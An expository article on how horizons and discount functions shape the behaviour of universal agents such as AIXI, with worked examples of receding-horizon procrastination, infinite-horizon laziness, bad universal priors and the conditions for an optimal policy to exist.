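# Horizons, discount functions and time consistency in universal agents

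## What is a universal agent, and where does the horizon enter?

A universal agent is a mathematical model of a decision-maker that has to do well in an environment it knows nothing about in advance, which may be anything a computer program could simulate. The best-known one is AIXI. Hutter set out the model in 2000 in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, and a small field called universal artificial intelligence has grown up around it. The field's textbook, *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, Quarel and Catt, 2024), builds AIXI from three older theories: sequential decision theory (how to choose a chain of actions), Bayesian inference (how to revise beliefs) and algorithmic information theory (how to measure simplicity by the length of a computer program). AIXI is incomputable, so nobody can run it, but researchers study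 it as an upper limit on what an intelligent agent could achieve.

AIXI maximises future reward, but this goal is incomplete until someone specifies how much of the future counts. Two agents with the same beliefs and rewards can act in opposite ways if one looks a single step ahead and the other looks a thousand. One way to specify this is a horizon, a cut-off date after which rewards no longer count. Another is a discount function, which gives later rewards less weight.

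### Actions, observations and rewards

In each cycle k = 1, 2, 3, …, the agent performs an action a_k, and the environment then returns an observation o_k and a reward r_k, a number between 0 and 1. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) gives the example of a robot. Its actions are motor movements and data packets sent over a network, its observations come from cameras and other sensors, and its reward comes from a human supervisor or from a module that checks whether the robot has reached a goal.

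The history before cycle k is the record a_1 o_1 r_1 … a_(k−1) o_(k−1) r_(k−1). A policy is a rule that gives an action for every possible history, including histories that will never occur. An environment assigns a probability to each observation and reward that might follow, given any history and next action. The only restriction is that these probabilities cannot depend on later actions.

This setting makes fewer assumptions than most of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that studies learning from reward. Reinforcement learning usually assumes that the latest observation contains everything relevant to the next decision, so an agent can return to a familiar situation and try something else. In this setting the whole history matters, and because it grows with every cycle, the agent never faces the same situation twice. The environment may also contain traps that no action can escape.

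### Planning in a known environment

AIμ is the agent that knows the true environment, μ, and maximises expected reward in it. Because it has nothing to learn, it is useful for studying planning alone.

AIμ plans by expectimax. It considers every action it could take now, every answer the environment might give, every action it could take after that answer, and so on to the last cycle that counts. Then it works backwards, averaging wherever the environment moves and taking the maximum wherever the agent moves. If the last cycle is m, the value of a history h before cycle k is

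V_k(h) = max over a_k of Σ over (o_k, r_k) of μ(o_k r_k | h a_k) · [ r_k + V_(k+1)(h a_k o_k r_k) ],

with V_(m+1) = 0, because nothing after cycle m counts.

A two-cycle example shows how it works. The environment has two buttons, A and B, and a lamp that turns red or green after the first press.

| Press in cycle 1 | Reward in cycle 1 | Lamp (probability) | Reward for A in cycle 2 | Reward for B in cycle 2 |
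|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | red (1) | 0.2 | 0 |
| B | 0 | green (0.6) | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | red (0.4) | 0 | 0.4 |

We can find the best first press by working backward from the second. After A, the best second press is A again, which gives 0.2. After B, the best second press is A if the lamp is green, which gives 1, and B if it is red, which gives 0.4. Pressing A in cycle 1 is therefore worth 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7, while pressing B is worth 0 + 0.6 · 1 + 0.4 · 0.4 = 0.76, so AIμ presses B.

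The alternation of maximum and average matters because pressing B first is worthwhile only if the agent can respond to what it then sees. An agent that had to fix both presses in advance could not use the lamp. B followed by A would earn 0.6 on average and B followed by B only 0.16, so the best fixed pair would be A followed by A, which would earn 0.7.

The end date matters as much. If rewards count only up to cycle 1, A is worth 0.5 and B is worth nothing, so the same agent in the same environment presses A.

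### From one environment to all of them

AIXI drops the assumption that the agent knows the true environment μ. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) replaces μ with a mixture of all computable environments. Each environment is a program q that reads the agent's actions and prints observations and rewards. Its weight is 2^(−ℓ(q)), where ℓ(q) is the program's length in bits. This weight is the probability of producing the program by tossing a fair coin for each bit. Each extra bit halves the weight, so the prior gives simple environments more weight without ruling out complicated ones.

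In the button example, suppose only two programs remain. The lamp turns green after B in a 10-bit program and red in an 11-bit program. (Real programs would be far longer, but only the difference in length matters.) The shorter program has twice the weight, so the agent gives green a probability of 2/3, and B is worth 2/3 · 1 + 1/3 · 0.4 = 0.8. If the agent presses B and the lamp turns red, it eliminates the shorter program, whose prediction was wrong. AIXI needs no other learning rule, because it sums only over programs that agree with the history so far, including each new observation.

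Writing x_t for the pair (o_t, r_t), the action of AIXI in cycle k is

a_k = argmax over a_k of Σ_(x_k) max_(a_(k+1)) Σ_(x_(k+1)) … max_(a_(m_k)) Σ_(x_(m_k)) (r_k + … + r_(m_k)) · ξ(x_1 … x_(m_k) | a_1 … a_(m_k)),

where ξ(x_1 … x_n | a_1 … a_n) is the sum of 2^(−ℓ(q)) over all programs q that answer the actions a_1 … a_n with x_1 … x_n. The actions and percepts before cycle k are the ones that really happened. The formula is the same expectimax as before with ξ in place of μ. No other agent has a higher expected reward under this mixture, as Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, explain, although in any particular environment some other agent may well do better.

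The formula uses a symbol, m_k, that has not yet been justified. It is the last cycle that the agent takes into account when it acts in cycle k, so it determines where the chain of maxima and sums stops and which rewards enter the total. The subscript allows it to change as the agent ages. If m_k = m for every k, the agent has a fixed lifetime that ends at cycle m. If m_k = k + H − 1, the agent has a receding horizon, which means that it always counts the next H rewards and the last cycle it considers moves forward as it ages.

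Hutter presented AIXI as a theory without adjustable parameters, but he conceded that the horizon is its "only significant arbitrariness". He thought the other choices were harmless, including the sets of possible actions, observations and rewards, and the universal machine that runs the programs. Changing the machine shifts program lengths by at most a constant.

Later work supports him on rewards but not on the universal machine. Catt (2022), in *On the Foundations of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, shows that a Bayesian agent with only two possible rewards can learn as well as one with a richer set, though two rewards cannot represent every problem. The choice of universal machine determines the prior, and Leike shows that an unlucky or malicious prior can make AIXI misbehave drastically, so "only" was too strong. The horizon is still a different kind of gap because it belongs to the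 agent's goal and not to its beliefs. Evidence can sometimes correct a bad prior, but the agent could not learn from any observation that it ought to care about a later date.

Twenty-three years later, Genewein and colleagues, including Hutter, still list a time horizon or discounting scheme among the things one must specify to define AIXI. They write that the trade-off between near and distant rewards has no unique optimal solution for tasks without a finite length.

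How much the choice of horizon matters depends on the environment. In pure prediction, the agent guesses the next symbol of a sequence and earns a reward if it is right. Its guess has no effect on later symbols, so an AIμ that maximises only the next reward makes the same guesses as one that looks a million cycles ahead. In chess, however, if the only reward is for winning, an agent with a horizon of one move sees no difference between its moves until the last one. Hutter adds that a finer reward, such as one for the number of pieces left on the board, would not make this horizon long enough.

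If the world consists of separate episodes, such as a series of games, and no episode lasts longer than l cycles or affects the next, then AIμ chooses the same action with any horizon of at least l cycles. In general, though, the choice of horizon may affect the action. In 2003 Hutter was unsure whether any sufficiently large number with a simple description would work as the horizon (he suggested 2^(2^16)), or whether the horizon would turn out to be a central problem for planning.

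### End dates and weights

Adding up all future rewards, with no end date, can give an infinite total. A policy that earns 1 in every cycle and a policy that earns 1/2 in every cycle then have the same infinite total, so the sum doesn't rank the better one higher. Hutter keeps m finite mainly for this reason, not to make the agent computable. Comparing policies over longer and longer finite stretches can also fail, because the best action may keep changing as the stretch grows.

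Weights offer another remedy. In 1937 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed, in *A Note on Measurement of Utility*, that a person maximises a sum of future utilities in which each further period of delay shrinks the weight by the same factor. The theory of universal agents uses the same device with more general weights. Leike defines a discount function as a list of weights γ_1, γ_2, γ_3, …, none of them negative, whose sum is finite. Write Γ_k = γ_k + γ_(k+1) + … for the weight still to come at cycle k. The value of a policy at that point is

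V_k = (1/Γ_k) · Σ_(t ≥ k) γ_t r_t,

averaged over the rewards that the policy might bring, given the history. Division by Γ_k keeps the value between 0 and 1. It has no influence on the choice of action, because Γ_k is the same for every action available in cycle k. With γ_t = 0.9^t, the policy that always earns 1 now has value 1 and the policy that always earns 1/2 has value 1/2, as one would want.

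An end date is the special case where γ_t = 1 up to cycle m and 0 afterwards. If the weights have a finite sum, the rewards are bounded, and the sets of actions and observations are finite, then every environment has a deterministic optimal policy.

Weights have the same effect as a cut-off, but they act gradually. In the two-button example with μ known, if all rewards after cycle 2 are zero and the reward of cycle 2 has weight g relative to that of cycle 1, button A is worth 0.5 + 0.2g and button B is worth 0.76g. At g = 0.9 the agent presses B, which is worth 0.684 compared with 0.68 for A. At g = 0.8 it presses A, which is worth 0.66 compared with 0.608 for B. The agent's choice switches at g ≈ 0.893.

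Leike gives each cycle's reward a fixed weight, so the reward of cycle 100 has weight γ_100 whether the agent is acting in cycle 1 or in cycle 99. With a receding horizon, the weight changes as the agent moves forward, because the reward of cycle 100 has no weight until that cycle is within H cycles. To cover both cases, let d_t^k be the weight that the agent, acting in cycle k, gives to the reward of cycle t. The value is again an average, now of Σ_(t ≥ k) d_t^k r_t, divided by the sum of the weights where that sum is finite. Discounting is age-dependent if d_t^k = γ_t, so that the weight depends only on the cycle t. It is sliding if the weight depends only on the delay t − k, and some sliding weights make an agent break its own plans.

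The table lists the main options. K(t) is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints the number t.

| Option | Weight d_t^k for t ≥ k | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed lifetime | 1 if t ≤ m, otherwise 0 | m |
| Receding horizon | 1 if t ≤ k + H − 1, otherwise 0 | H |
| Infinite horizon | 1 | none |
| Geometric | γ^t | 0 < γ < 1 |
| Hyperbolic | 1/(1 + κ(t − k))^β | κ > 0, β > 1 |
| Power | t^(−β) | β > 1 |
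| Subgeometric | e^(−√t)/√t | none |
| Universal | 2^(−K(t)) | none |

Geometric weights count as both age-dependent and sliding, because dividing γ^t by γ^k gives γ^(t−k), and a common factor on all the weights changes no decision. Hyperbolic weights 1/(1 + κ(t − k))^β have a finite sum when β > 1. When β = 1 the sum is infinite, so an agent that uses these weights also needs an end date.

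## Why not give the agent a fixed lifetime or a fixed number of steps to look ahead?

The two simplest choices for m_k are a fixed lifetime of m cycles and a receding horizon of H cycles. Each needs only one number and keeps the total reward finite. The main problem with a fixed lifetime is that nobody knows m. A receding horizon has a worse problem, because the agent can keep planning forever to collect a reward and never collect it.

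### Known and unknown lifetimes

If the agent will run for m cycles, m_k = m is the right choice. Hutter notes that an agent that recalculates its best action in every cycle then acts like the policy that maximises the expected value of r_1 + … + r_m from the start. This is because the value V_k(h) in the expectimax recursion depends on the history h and on m, but not on when the agent calculates it. In cycle 1 the agent works out what it would do in cycle 50 after each possible history. In cycle 50 it repeats the calculation with the same rewards and gets the same answer. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, call this property time consistency. In every environment, when the agent reaches a history, it chooses the action it had earlier planned for that history.

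Hutter writes that the lifetime m is always finite in practice, but usually nobody knows it in advance, because how long people are willing to run an agent depends on how good its outputs are. The problem is circular because the agent needs m to choose its actions, which in turn help determine m. *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability* (Hutter, 2000), a shorter paper from the end of the same year as the first AIXI paper, added that the lifetime might not be finite.

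An environment from Lattimore and Hutter's paper shows how a wrong m can make the agent do badly. In each cycle the agent can wait, which gives no reward, or stop. If it stops in cycle n, it receives a reward of n/(n+1) once and nothing afterwards. The reward for stopping is therefore 1/2 in cycle 1, 2/3 in cycle 2, 3/4 in cycle 3 and so on. It grows every cycle, but by less each time.

Suppose an agent receives a single reward of k/(k+1) for stopping in cycle k. An agent with lifetime m waits until cycle m, since that is the largest reward it counts. With m = 1000 it earns 1000/1001, or about 0.999, after passing up 0.9 in cycle 9 and 0.99 in cycle 99. Waiting about 900 cycles beyond cycle 99 gains it less than 0.01, and if its owner switches it off in cycle 999, it earns nothing. Hutter had such cases in mind when he wrote that good outputs should not come much later for the sake of a marginal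 gain in reward. He considered shrinking later rewards to prevent this, but the rate at which they shrink would be another arbitrary choice.

If the lifetime m is too short and the agent is still running in cycle m + 1, every action has value 0, so the agent may do anything. Before that, it has no reason to save anything it will need after cycle m.

### A very large and simple number

Hutter's suggested horizon, 2^(2^16), is so large that nobody would need to know the agent's real lifetime. It has 19,729 digits but can be described in a few symbols. Most numbers of that size take about 65,000 bits to write down, so choosing one of them would put that much arbitrary information into the definition of the agent.

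The suggested horizon is far longer than any lifetime Hutter expected an agent to have. In a sketch of realistic sizes, he put the lifetime at about 2^32 cycles, or 136 years at one cycle per second. In December 2000 he wrote that most problems of balancing exploration (trying actions to see what they do) against exploitation (using what already works) vanish with a sufficiently large horizon, a sufficiently general prior, or both. An agent with a long future has more time to benefit from what it learns.

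Both papers from 2000 already express his doubt whether such a number would be enough, in almost the same words as the 2003 text. There is evidence for and against this doubt.

The exact number of steps hardly matters in separate episodes whose length does not depend on the agent, because every long enough horizon leads to the same action. This can fail when the agent affects how long episodes last. In his first paper on AIXI, Hutter considered a series of games in which the players make a fixed total number of moves, so shorter games leave room for more games. The stronger player wants to keep games short and may even prefer a quick draw to a long win, while the weaker player wants to prolong them.

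Suppose the agent can win the current game in 40 moves or take a draw after 10, and that it will win every later game in 20 moves. If it counts the next 40 moves, both plans bring one win. If it counts 50, the draw is better because it leaves time for two wins. At 60 the plans tie again, and at 70 the draw allows three wins while the other plan allows two. The best action therefore depends on the horizon, even though no game lasts longer than 40 moves. Hutter thought that a horizon much longer than the average game would be good enough in practice, since the details of distant games hardly affect the current one.

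Choosing too large a horizon does more harm in the stopping environment. An agent with a horizon of 2^(2^16) would wait that many cycles before stopping, so if it lived for only 2^32 cycles, it would receive no reward.

Hutter raised another objection to large horizons in 2000. AIXI plans with the mixture ξ because ξ approaches the true environment μ as the agent gains experience. He had proved this for forecasts a limited number of cycles ahead, and these become reliable only when the agent's past is much longer than the stretch it is forecasting. An agent with a fixed lifetime spends the first half of its life forecasting further ahead than it has lived. In April he wrote that such an agent never meets the condition, which was too strong, because in the last tenth of its life its past is at least nine times as long as its future. In December he limited the claim to lifetimes that grow without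 bound. An agent that lives for 2^32 cycles with a horizon of 2^(2^16) also never meets the condition.

His answer was that errors about the distant future might act like random noise, with less and less influence on the current action. He could prove this for independent episodes, where the distant future doesn't matter anyway, but it remained a conjecture for other environments. His 2003 discussion of the horizon leaves out the objection.

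### A prior that the agent cannot outlive

A finite lifetime also limits how much the agent can learn. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that for any finite lifetime m, some universal machine gives the agent a bad prior that experience never corrects. Under this prior, called the indifference prior, every policy is optimal.

Suppose that the agent has two actions, 0 and 1. Leike and Hutter start with an ordinary universal machine U and define a new machine U′ by

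U′(s_1 … s_m p, a_1 … a_t) = U(p, (a_1 xor s_1) … (a_t xor s_t)), with s_k = 0 for k > m.

Xor leaves an action unchanged if s_k = 0 and swaps it for the other action if s_k = 1. The first m bits of a program for U′ are therefore a mask that determines in which cycles the machine swaps the agent's action. The rest is a program p for the old machine, which receives the actions after the swaps. Because each bit of a program counts as a coin toss, every mask is equally likely.

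To find the probability of the percepts x_1 … x_m after the actions a_1 … a_m, we add up the weights of all programs that give this answer:

ξ′(x_1 … x_m | a_1 … a_m) = Σ_s Σ_p 2^(−m−ℓ(p)),

where s runs over all 2^m masks and p over the programs with which U answers the swapped actions by x_1 … x_m. As s runs through all the masks, the swapped actions run through all 2^m possible strings of actions, each exactly once. This is true whichever actions the agent chose, so the sum is the same for all of them. The agent's actions have no effect on the probability of anything it sees up to cycle m, and it does not count rewards after cycle m. With more than two actions, the same proof works if the mask shifts each action by some number of places around a circle.

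A single program p shows why experience does not help. It gives a reward of 1 for action 1 and 0 for action 0. If the first bit of the mask is 0, action 1 is rewarded in cycle 1, and if the bit is 1, action 0 is rewarded. The bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so each action has an expected reward of 1/2. If the agent tries action 1 and gets the reward, it can infer that the first bit was 0. But the second bit is an independent coin toss, so in cycle 2 each action again has an expected reward of 1/2. The same is true in every cycle for the rest of the agent's lifetime, so AIXI's actions under this prior depend entirely on how it breaks ties.

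The new prior still gives every computable environment a positive weight, so it is universal by the usual definition. The theorem shows that universality alone does not guarantee sensible behaviour within a finite lifetime. It doesn't show that AIXI would be indifferent on a machine anyone would want to use. Leike and Hutter call their machine unnatural because it has no programs of m bits or fewer. For a lifetime of 2^32 cycles, even the shortest program would be more than half a gigabyte long. The machine also has to be built for a particular lifetime. If the agent lives longer than m cycles on the same machine, its later actions reach the environment without any swaps, and the theorem no longer holds.

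Pure prediction has a similar weakness. If the shortest program for a computable binary sequence is n bits long, a predictor that uses a universal prior makes at most about n errors on that sequence. When n is greater than m, this bound allows an error on every one of the first m symbols.

Leike and Hutter also prove that for any policy π and any finite lifetime, some universal prior makes π the only optimal policy. This prior gives a large weight to an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows π but gives no further reward once the agent departs from it. An agent with this prior never departs, so it never learns whether departing would really end its rewards. It would risk departing only if it expected almost no reward from following π. A finite lifetime allows only finitely many histories, so a designer can make the weight large enough to deter departure in all of them.

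Bad priors are a problem for AIXI even without a final cycle. If its discount weights have a finite sum, then for any computable policy π and any margin, however small, some universal prior makes AIXI earn within that margin of what π earns in every environment. With a finite lifetime, the failure can also be total, with no later cycle in which the agent might recover.

### A window that moves with the agent

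A receding horizon, where the agent always looks the same number of steps ahead, seems to avoid these difficulties. Nobody has to know when the agent's life will end. And because the number of steps is fixed, the agent's past eventually becomes much longer than the period it has to forecast, as Hutter's result on forecasts requires.

In the stopping environment, looking a fixed number of steps ahead leads to the worst possible outcome. Lattimore and Hutter consider an agent with H = 2, which counts the rewards of the current cycle and the next. In cycle 1 it can stop for a reward of 1/2, or wait and stop in cycle 2 for 2/3, so it waits. In cycle 2 it can stop for 2/3, but it now also counts cycle 3, where stopping would give 3/4, so it waits again. In cycle n, stopping gives n/(n+1), while stopping one cycle later gives (n+1)/(n+2), which is always larger, by 1/((n+1)(n+2)). The agent therefore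 always plans to stop in the next cycle and never receives any reward.

A longer window does not help. With H = 1000, the agent plans in cycle 1 to stop in cycle 1000, plans in cycle 2 to stop in cycle 1001, and never stops. Only H = 1 works here, because an agent that counts only the current reward takes the 1/2 immediately and so does better than any agent with a longer window.

Lattimore and Hutter compare this with an agent that uses geometric discounting. With γ = 0.9, stopping in cycle n is worth 0.9^n · n/(n+1), which is 0.450, 0.540, 0.547 and 0.525 for cycles 1 to 4 and keeps falling after that. The agent therefore plans to stop in cycle 3. In cycle 3 it still compares 0.547 for stopping with 0.525 for waiting one more cycle, so it does stop, and it receives a reward of 3/4. In general, waiting one more cycle is worthwhile in cycle n only if γ is greater than 1 − 1/(n+1)². This threshold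 approaches 1 as n grows, so an agent with any γ below 1 eventually stops. With γ = 0.999, it stops in cycle 31.

| Agent | Plan in cycle 1 | What the agent does | Reward received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receding horizon, H = 1 | stop in cycle 1 | stops in cycle 1 | 0.5 |
| Receding horizon, H = 2 | stop in cycle 2 | never stops | 0 |
| Receding horizon, H = 1000 | stop in cycle 1000 | never stops | 0 |
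| Fixed lifetime, m = 1000 | stop in cycle 1000 | stops in cycle 1000 | 0.999 |
| Geometric, γ = 0.9 | stop in cycle 3 | stops in cycle 3 | 0.75 |

The agents with H = 1000 and m = 1000 use the same formula in cycle 1 and make the same plan, but only the agent with m = 1000 carries it out.

### Where the formula goes wrong

The cause is in AIXI's formula, and it has nothing to do with uncertainty about the environment. AIμ, which knows the environment perfectly, fails in the same way. With H = 2, AIμ chooses its action in cycle 1 by calculating

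max over a_1 of Σ_(x_1) max over a_2 of Σ_(x_2) (r_1 + r_2) · μ(x_1 x_2 | a_1 a_2).

The inner maximum is there to work out what the agent will do in cycle 2. By that point r_1 is already settled, so this maximum picks the action with the highest expected r_2 and ignores everything later. But when cycle 2 arrives, the agent calculates

max over a_2 of Σ_(x_2) max over a_3 of Σ_(x_3) (r_2 + r_3) · μ(x_2 x_3 | a_1 x_1 a_2 a_3).

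Here the agent must choose a_2 for its effect on both r_2 and r_3. In the first calculation, the agent in cycle 2 looks one cycle ahead and stops for a reward of 2/3, but the real agent in cycle 2 looks two cycles ahead and waits.

The same mismatch occurs with any H above 1. In cycle k, the agent plans its action for cycle k + j as if its life would end in cycle k + H − 1, with only H − j rewards left to count. When it reaches cycle k + j, it counts H rewards again. A window that grows with age does not remove the mismatch. If the agent looks 2k cycles ahead in cycle k, it always has at least one later cycle in view, and in the stopping environment it also waits for ever.

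Hutter changed his explanation of why the agent's policy can differ from one cycle to the next. In April 2000 he attributed the difference to the arrival of a new percept. But a new percept alone would not change the plan, because a policy already contains an action for every possible percept. In 2003 he wrote instead that the policies can differ if m_k moves. He added that with a constant m, the agent that recalculates in every cycle is AIμ with lifetime m.

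Lattimore and Hutter say that an agent that plans this way believes it is time-consistent when it may not be. Experience cannot correct this mistake. After a thousand cycles of waiting, the history contains a thousand broken plans, and a person who read it would expect another. But AIXI uses its history only to predict observations and rewards, not its own later actions. It assumes that those actions will maximize expected reward up to the current horizon, but the horizon will have moved by the time it chooses them.

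### Why game-playing programs seldom stall

Many programs for games such as chess use a receding horizon, meaning that they search a fixed number of moves ahead and repeat this on the next move. Lattimore and Hutter nevertheless think that serious trouble of this kind is rare in these programs. They presume, without measurements, that this is because most strategic games do not have rewards like those of the stopping environment.

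The agent stalls only if there is a prize that it can take at any time, that grows with every cycle of waiting and that nobody can take away. Chess doesn't meet the last two conditions, because a win is worth no more on move 31 than on move 30, and a player who delays it gives the opponent another move. A program that gives the same score to a win on this move and a win three moves later could still keep choosing the later one, but a small bonus for earlier wins would prevent this.

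The problem disappears if the search reaches the end of the game. Hutter shows that in a series of independent games of fixed length n, against an opponent who always makes the best reply, AIμ with any horizon of at least n also plays the best move, and that rewards from later games don't affect its choice. The window still moves forward with every move, but it always reaches at least the end of the current game. The last reward that matters is the result of that game, which comes at a fixed time, so the agent behaves as if it had a fixed lifetime until the game is over.

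Programs that cannot search that far must stop at some depth and estimate the rest. This does little harm if the program cuts off a time-consistent discount function where the remaining weights are small, and Lattimore and Hutter prove a bound on the loss. The window with H = 2 is dangerous because it gives full weight to the next cycle and none to the one after.

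## Why does an agent that weighs all future rewards equally put things off for ever?

An agent with an infinite horizon gives every future reward a weight of 1, so nobody has to choose a lifetime or a number of steps for it. The weights also stay the same as the agent ages, so it has no reason to break its plans as an agent with a receding horizon does. But there may be no best plan, and the agent can then keep preparing for a larger reward without ever collecting one.

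The sum of all future rewards can be infinite, so the agent's action needs another definition. The obvious one is the limit, as m grows, of the best action in cycle k for a lifetime of m cycles. If that action stops changing once m is large enough, the agent with the infinite horizon takes it.

### Working for a holiday that never comes

Hutter tried this definition on an environment that he introduced with the words "immortal agents are lazy". In each cycle the agent either works, which gives no reward, or rests, which gives a reward of 1 but only if the agent has earned the rest. Working for s cycles in a row earns s² cycles of rest.

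Long stretches of work are much better than short ones. Two separate stretches of 5 cycles earn 25 + 25 = 50 cycles of holiday, while a single stretch of 10 earns 100. So an AIμ with lifetime m does all its work first and rests until the end. It chooses s so that the work and the holiday exactly fill its life:

s + s² = m, which gives a total reward of s² = m + 1/2 − √(m + 1/4).

With m = 110, the agent works for 10 cycles and rests for 100. If it worked for 11, only 99 cycles would be left for rest. If it worked for 9, it could rest for 81, then work for 4 of the remaining 20 cycles and rest for 16, for a total of 97 cycles of rest. Alternating between 2 cycles of work and 4 of rest would give it only 72.

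| Lifetime m | Cycles of work | Total reward | First reward in cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | 10 | 100 | 11 |
| 10,100 | 100 | 10,000 | 101 |
| 1,001,000 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,001 |
| no end | all | 0 | never |

For any finite lifetime this is sensible behaviour. As the lifetime grows, the share of it the agent spends working falls, from 9% in the first row to 0.1% in the third, but the number of cycles it works grows without limit. In cycle k, every agent with a lifetime of at least k + k² is still working, so the limit of their actions is to work. This holds for every k, so the agent with no end date works in every cycle, never takes the holiday and earns nothing.

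*General Discounting versus Average Reward* (Hutter, 2006) gives a simpler example, the stopping environment with the rewards moved back by one cycle. The agent earns nothing while it chooses action a, and the first time it chooses action b, in cycle k, it receives a single reward of (k − 1)/k. An agent with lifetime m again waits until cycle m. As m grows, the agent waits longer, and in the limit it always chooses a and earns 0, although it could have earned a reward arbitrarily close to 1.

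### Why the limit earns nothing

Write π_m for the policy that chooses b for the first time in cycle m, and π_∞ for the policy that never chooses it. As m grows, π_m agrees with π_∞ for longer and longer, so the policies converge. Their values converge too, but to something else:

V(π_m) = (m − 1)/m → 1, while V(π_∞) = 0.

Each delay increases the total reward, but an agent that delays for ever receives none of these increases, because it never reaches the cycle in which the reward would arrive.

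Defining the limit differently would not help, because there is no best policy. Any policy that chooses b in cycle k has a lower value than the one that chooses b in cycle k + 1. The least upper bound of the values is 1, and no policy reaches it. AIμ has this problem even though it knows the environment fully and its weights do not change over time.

The failure is slightly different in the holiday environment, where very good policies for an endless life exist. The agent could work for 1 cycle and rest for 1, then work for 2 and rest for 4, then work for 3 and rest for 9, and so on. After 10 such rounds it has rested in 385 of 440 cycles, or 87.5%, and after 100 rounds in 98.5%, so its average reward approaches 1. But its total reward is infinite, as is that of an agent that alternates between 2 cycles of work and 4 of rest, so comparing their plain sums doesn't show which is better. Taking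 the limit of the best actions for finite lifetimes gives the policy with a total reward of 0.

### When a best policy exists

*General Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) proved that a best policy exists if the weight the agent gives to the distant future shrinks in the right way. The proof relies on compactness and continuity.

The set of all policies is compact, which means that every infinite list of policies contains an infinite sublist that converges to a policy. Lattimore and Hutter measure the distance between two policies by e^(−T), where T is the first cycle in which they choose different actions after some history, so policies that agree for longer are closer together. With finitely many actions and observations, and a reward that depends only on the history and the action, there are only finitely many ways to behave up to any given cycle. Infinitely many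 policies on the list must therefore agree in cycle 1, infinitely many of those must also agree in cycle 2, and so on. The actions on which they agree make up the limiting policy.

This is also true in Hutter's two examples. But they lack continuity, the property that policies close together have nearly the same value. The policy that chooses b in cycle 1000 and the policy that never chooses b agree for the first 999 cycles, so the distance between them is e^(−1000), but their values are 0.999 and 0.

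Weights with a finite sum solve this problem. If two policies agree up to cycle t, only later rewards can make their values differ. No reward exceeds 1, so the difference is at most Γ_(t+1), the total weight of the remaining cycles, which goes to zero as t grows. With weights 0.9^t, two policies that agree for 100 cycles differ in value by less than 0.0003. Choosing b in cycle 100 is then worth almost as little as never choosing it, so an agent gains nothing by postponing b indefinitely. Because the difference goes to zero, value is a continuous function of the policy. The set of policies is compact, so some policy attains the maximum value.

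The weights must have a finite sum, not just fall towards zero. Suppose the agent in the holiday environment can take only one holiday and uses hyperbolic weights with κ = 1 and β = 1, so that in cycle 1 it gives cycle t the weight 1/t. Working for 10 cycles is then worth about 2.35, and working for 100 about 4.61. The value of working for s cycles grows without bound, roughly like the logarithm of s + 1, so there is again no best time to stop working. With weights 1/t², working for 1 cycle is worth 0.25 and working for 10 only 0.09, and the agent takes its holiday in cycle 2.

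If the weights have an infinite sum, a best policy still exists in some environments. Lattimore and Hutter's condition is that the expected weighted reward still to come vanishes for all policies together:

lim_(t→∞) sup_π E_π [ Σ_(i ≥ t) d_i^k r_i ] = 0,

where E_π is the expectation under policy π and the supremum is the least upper bound over all policies. Weights with a finite sum meet this condition in every environment. Equal weights meet it only where the rewards dry up whatever the agent does, as in a game that is certain to end by a known date.

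The supremum is essential. In their 2011 paper, Lattimore and Hutter required only that the remaining value vanish for each policy separately, and claimed the same theorem. Hutter's example with the single reward is a counterexample. A policy that chooses b in cycle 1000 earns nothing afterwards, and a policy that never chooses b earns nothing at all. Every policy therefore meets the older condition, but no best policy exists. The 2011 proof of continuity fails where it compares a fixed policy with others that converge to it. Those other policies change with t, so a limit for each policy separately does not cover them. The newer condition excludes the example because, however large t is, some policy still has a reward of almost 1 ahead of it.

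### Attempts to keep the infinite horizon

An infinite horizon would remove AIXI's last arbitrary number, so there have been several attempts to make it work. Hutter's own attempt in 2003 dealt with the case where the actions have no limit because the best action keeps switching as the lifetime m grows. For each m, he collected the actions that are best in cycle k for at least one of the lifetimes m, m + 1, m + 2 and so on. As m increases, this set can lose actions but never becomes empty. Since there are only finitely many actions, at least one is never lost, and the agent may take any such action. If A is best for even lifetimes and B for odd ones, it may take either.

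This definition always yields an action and has no parameters. But in the holiday environment, work is the only action in the set once m is at least k + k². The actions therefore have a limit, and the agent works for ever, as before.

An agent could instead maximise its average reward, the limit of (r_1 + … + r_m)/m as m grows. This limit stays finite, but changing the first K rewards changes the average over m cycles by at most K/m, which goes to zero. The agent could therefore do anything for its first million cycles and lose nothing by this measure, provided that it behaved well afterwards. Hutter considers this indifference between early and late rewards tolerable for a finite lifetime, where the agent must still collect the rewards before cycle m, but potentially catastrophic without an end date.

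In the environment with the single reward, every policy has an average of 0, so never choosing b is as good as any other policy. In the holiday environment the average does distinguish between good and bad policies, since the schedule of growing stretches has an average of 1 and endless work has an average of 0. But working for one extra cycle before starting the schedule leaves its average at 1, and so does working for another cycle after that. An agent that chooses afresh in every cycle and settles ties in favour of work therefore never starts the schedule, even though each of its choices is the beginning of some optimal policy.

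The average may also fail to exist. Hutter gives a sequence of rewards that starts with a single 1, followed by two 0s, four 1s, eight 0s and so on, each run twice as long as the one before. The average falls to 1/3 at the end of every run of 0s and rises to about 2/3 at the end of every run of 1s, and it never settles. (He also proves that where the long-run average and the long-run discounted value both exist, they are equal, provided that the weights never increase.)

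A finer measure, the differential gain, adds up the amounts by which the rewards exceed the long-run average. Two policies with the same average can have different gains, so a finite delay matters again. In the environment with the single reward, the average is 0, so the gain of choosing b in cycle k is (k − 1)/k. Never choosing b is now as bad as it should be, but the original difficulty returns because the gain has no maximum. In general environments the gain may also oscillate. If one policy earns 1, 0, 1, 0, … and another earns 0, 1, 0, 1, …, the first is ahead by 1 after every odd cycle and tied after every even one, so the difference between their totals has no limit. Hutter didn't mind infinite gains, which can still be ranked, but he saw the lack of a limit as the old convergence problem in another form.

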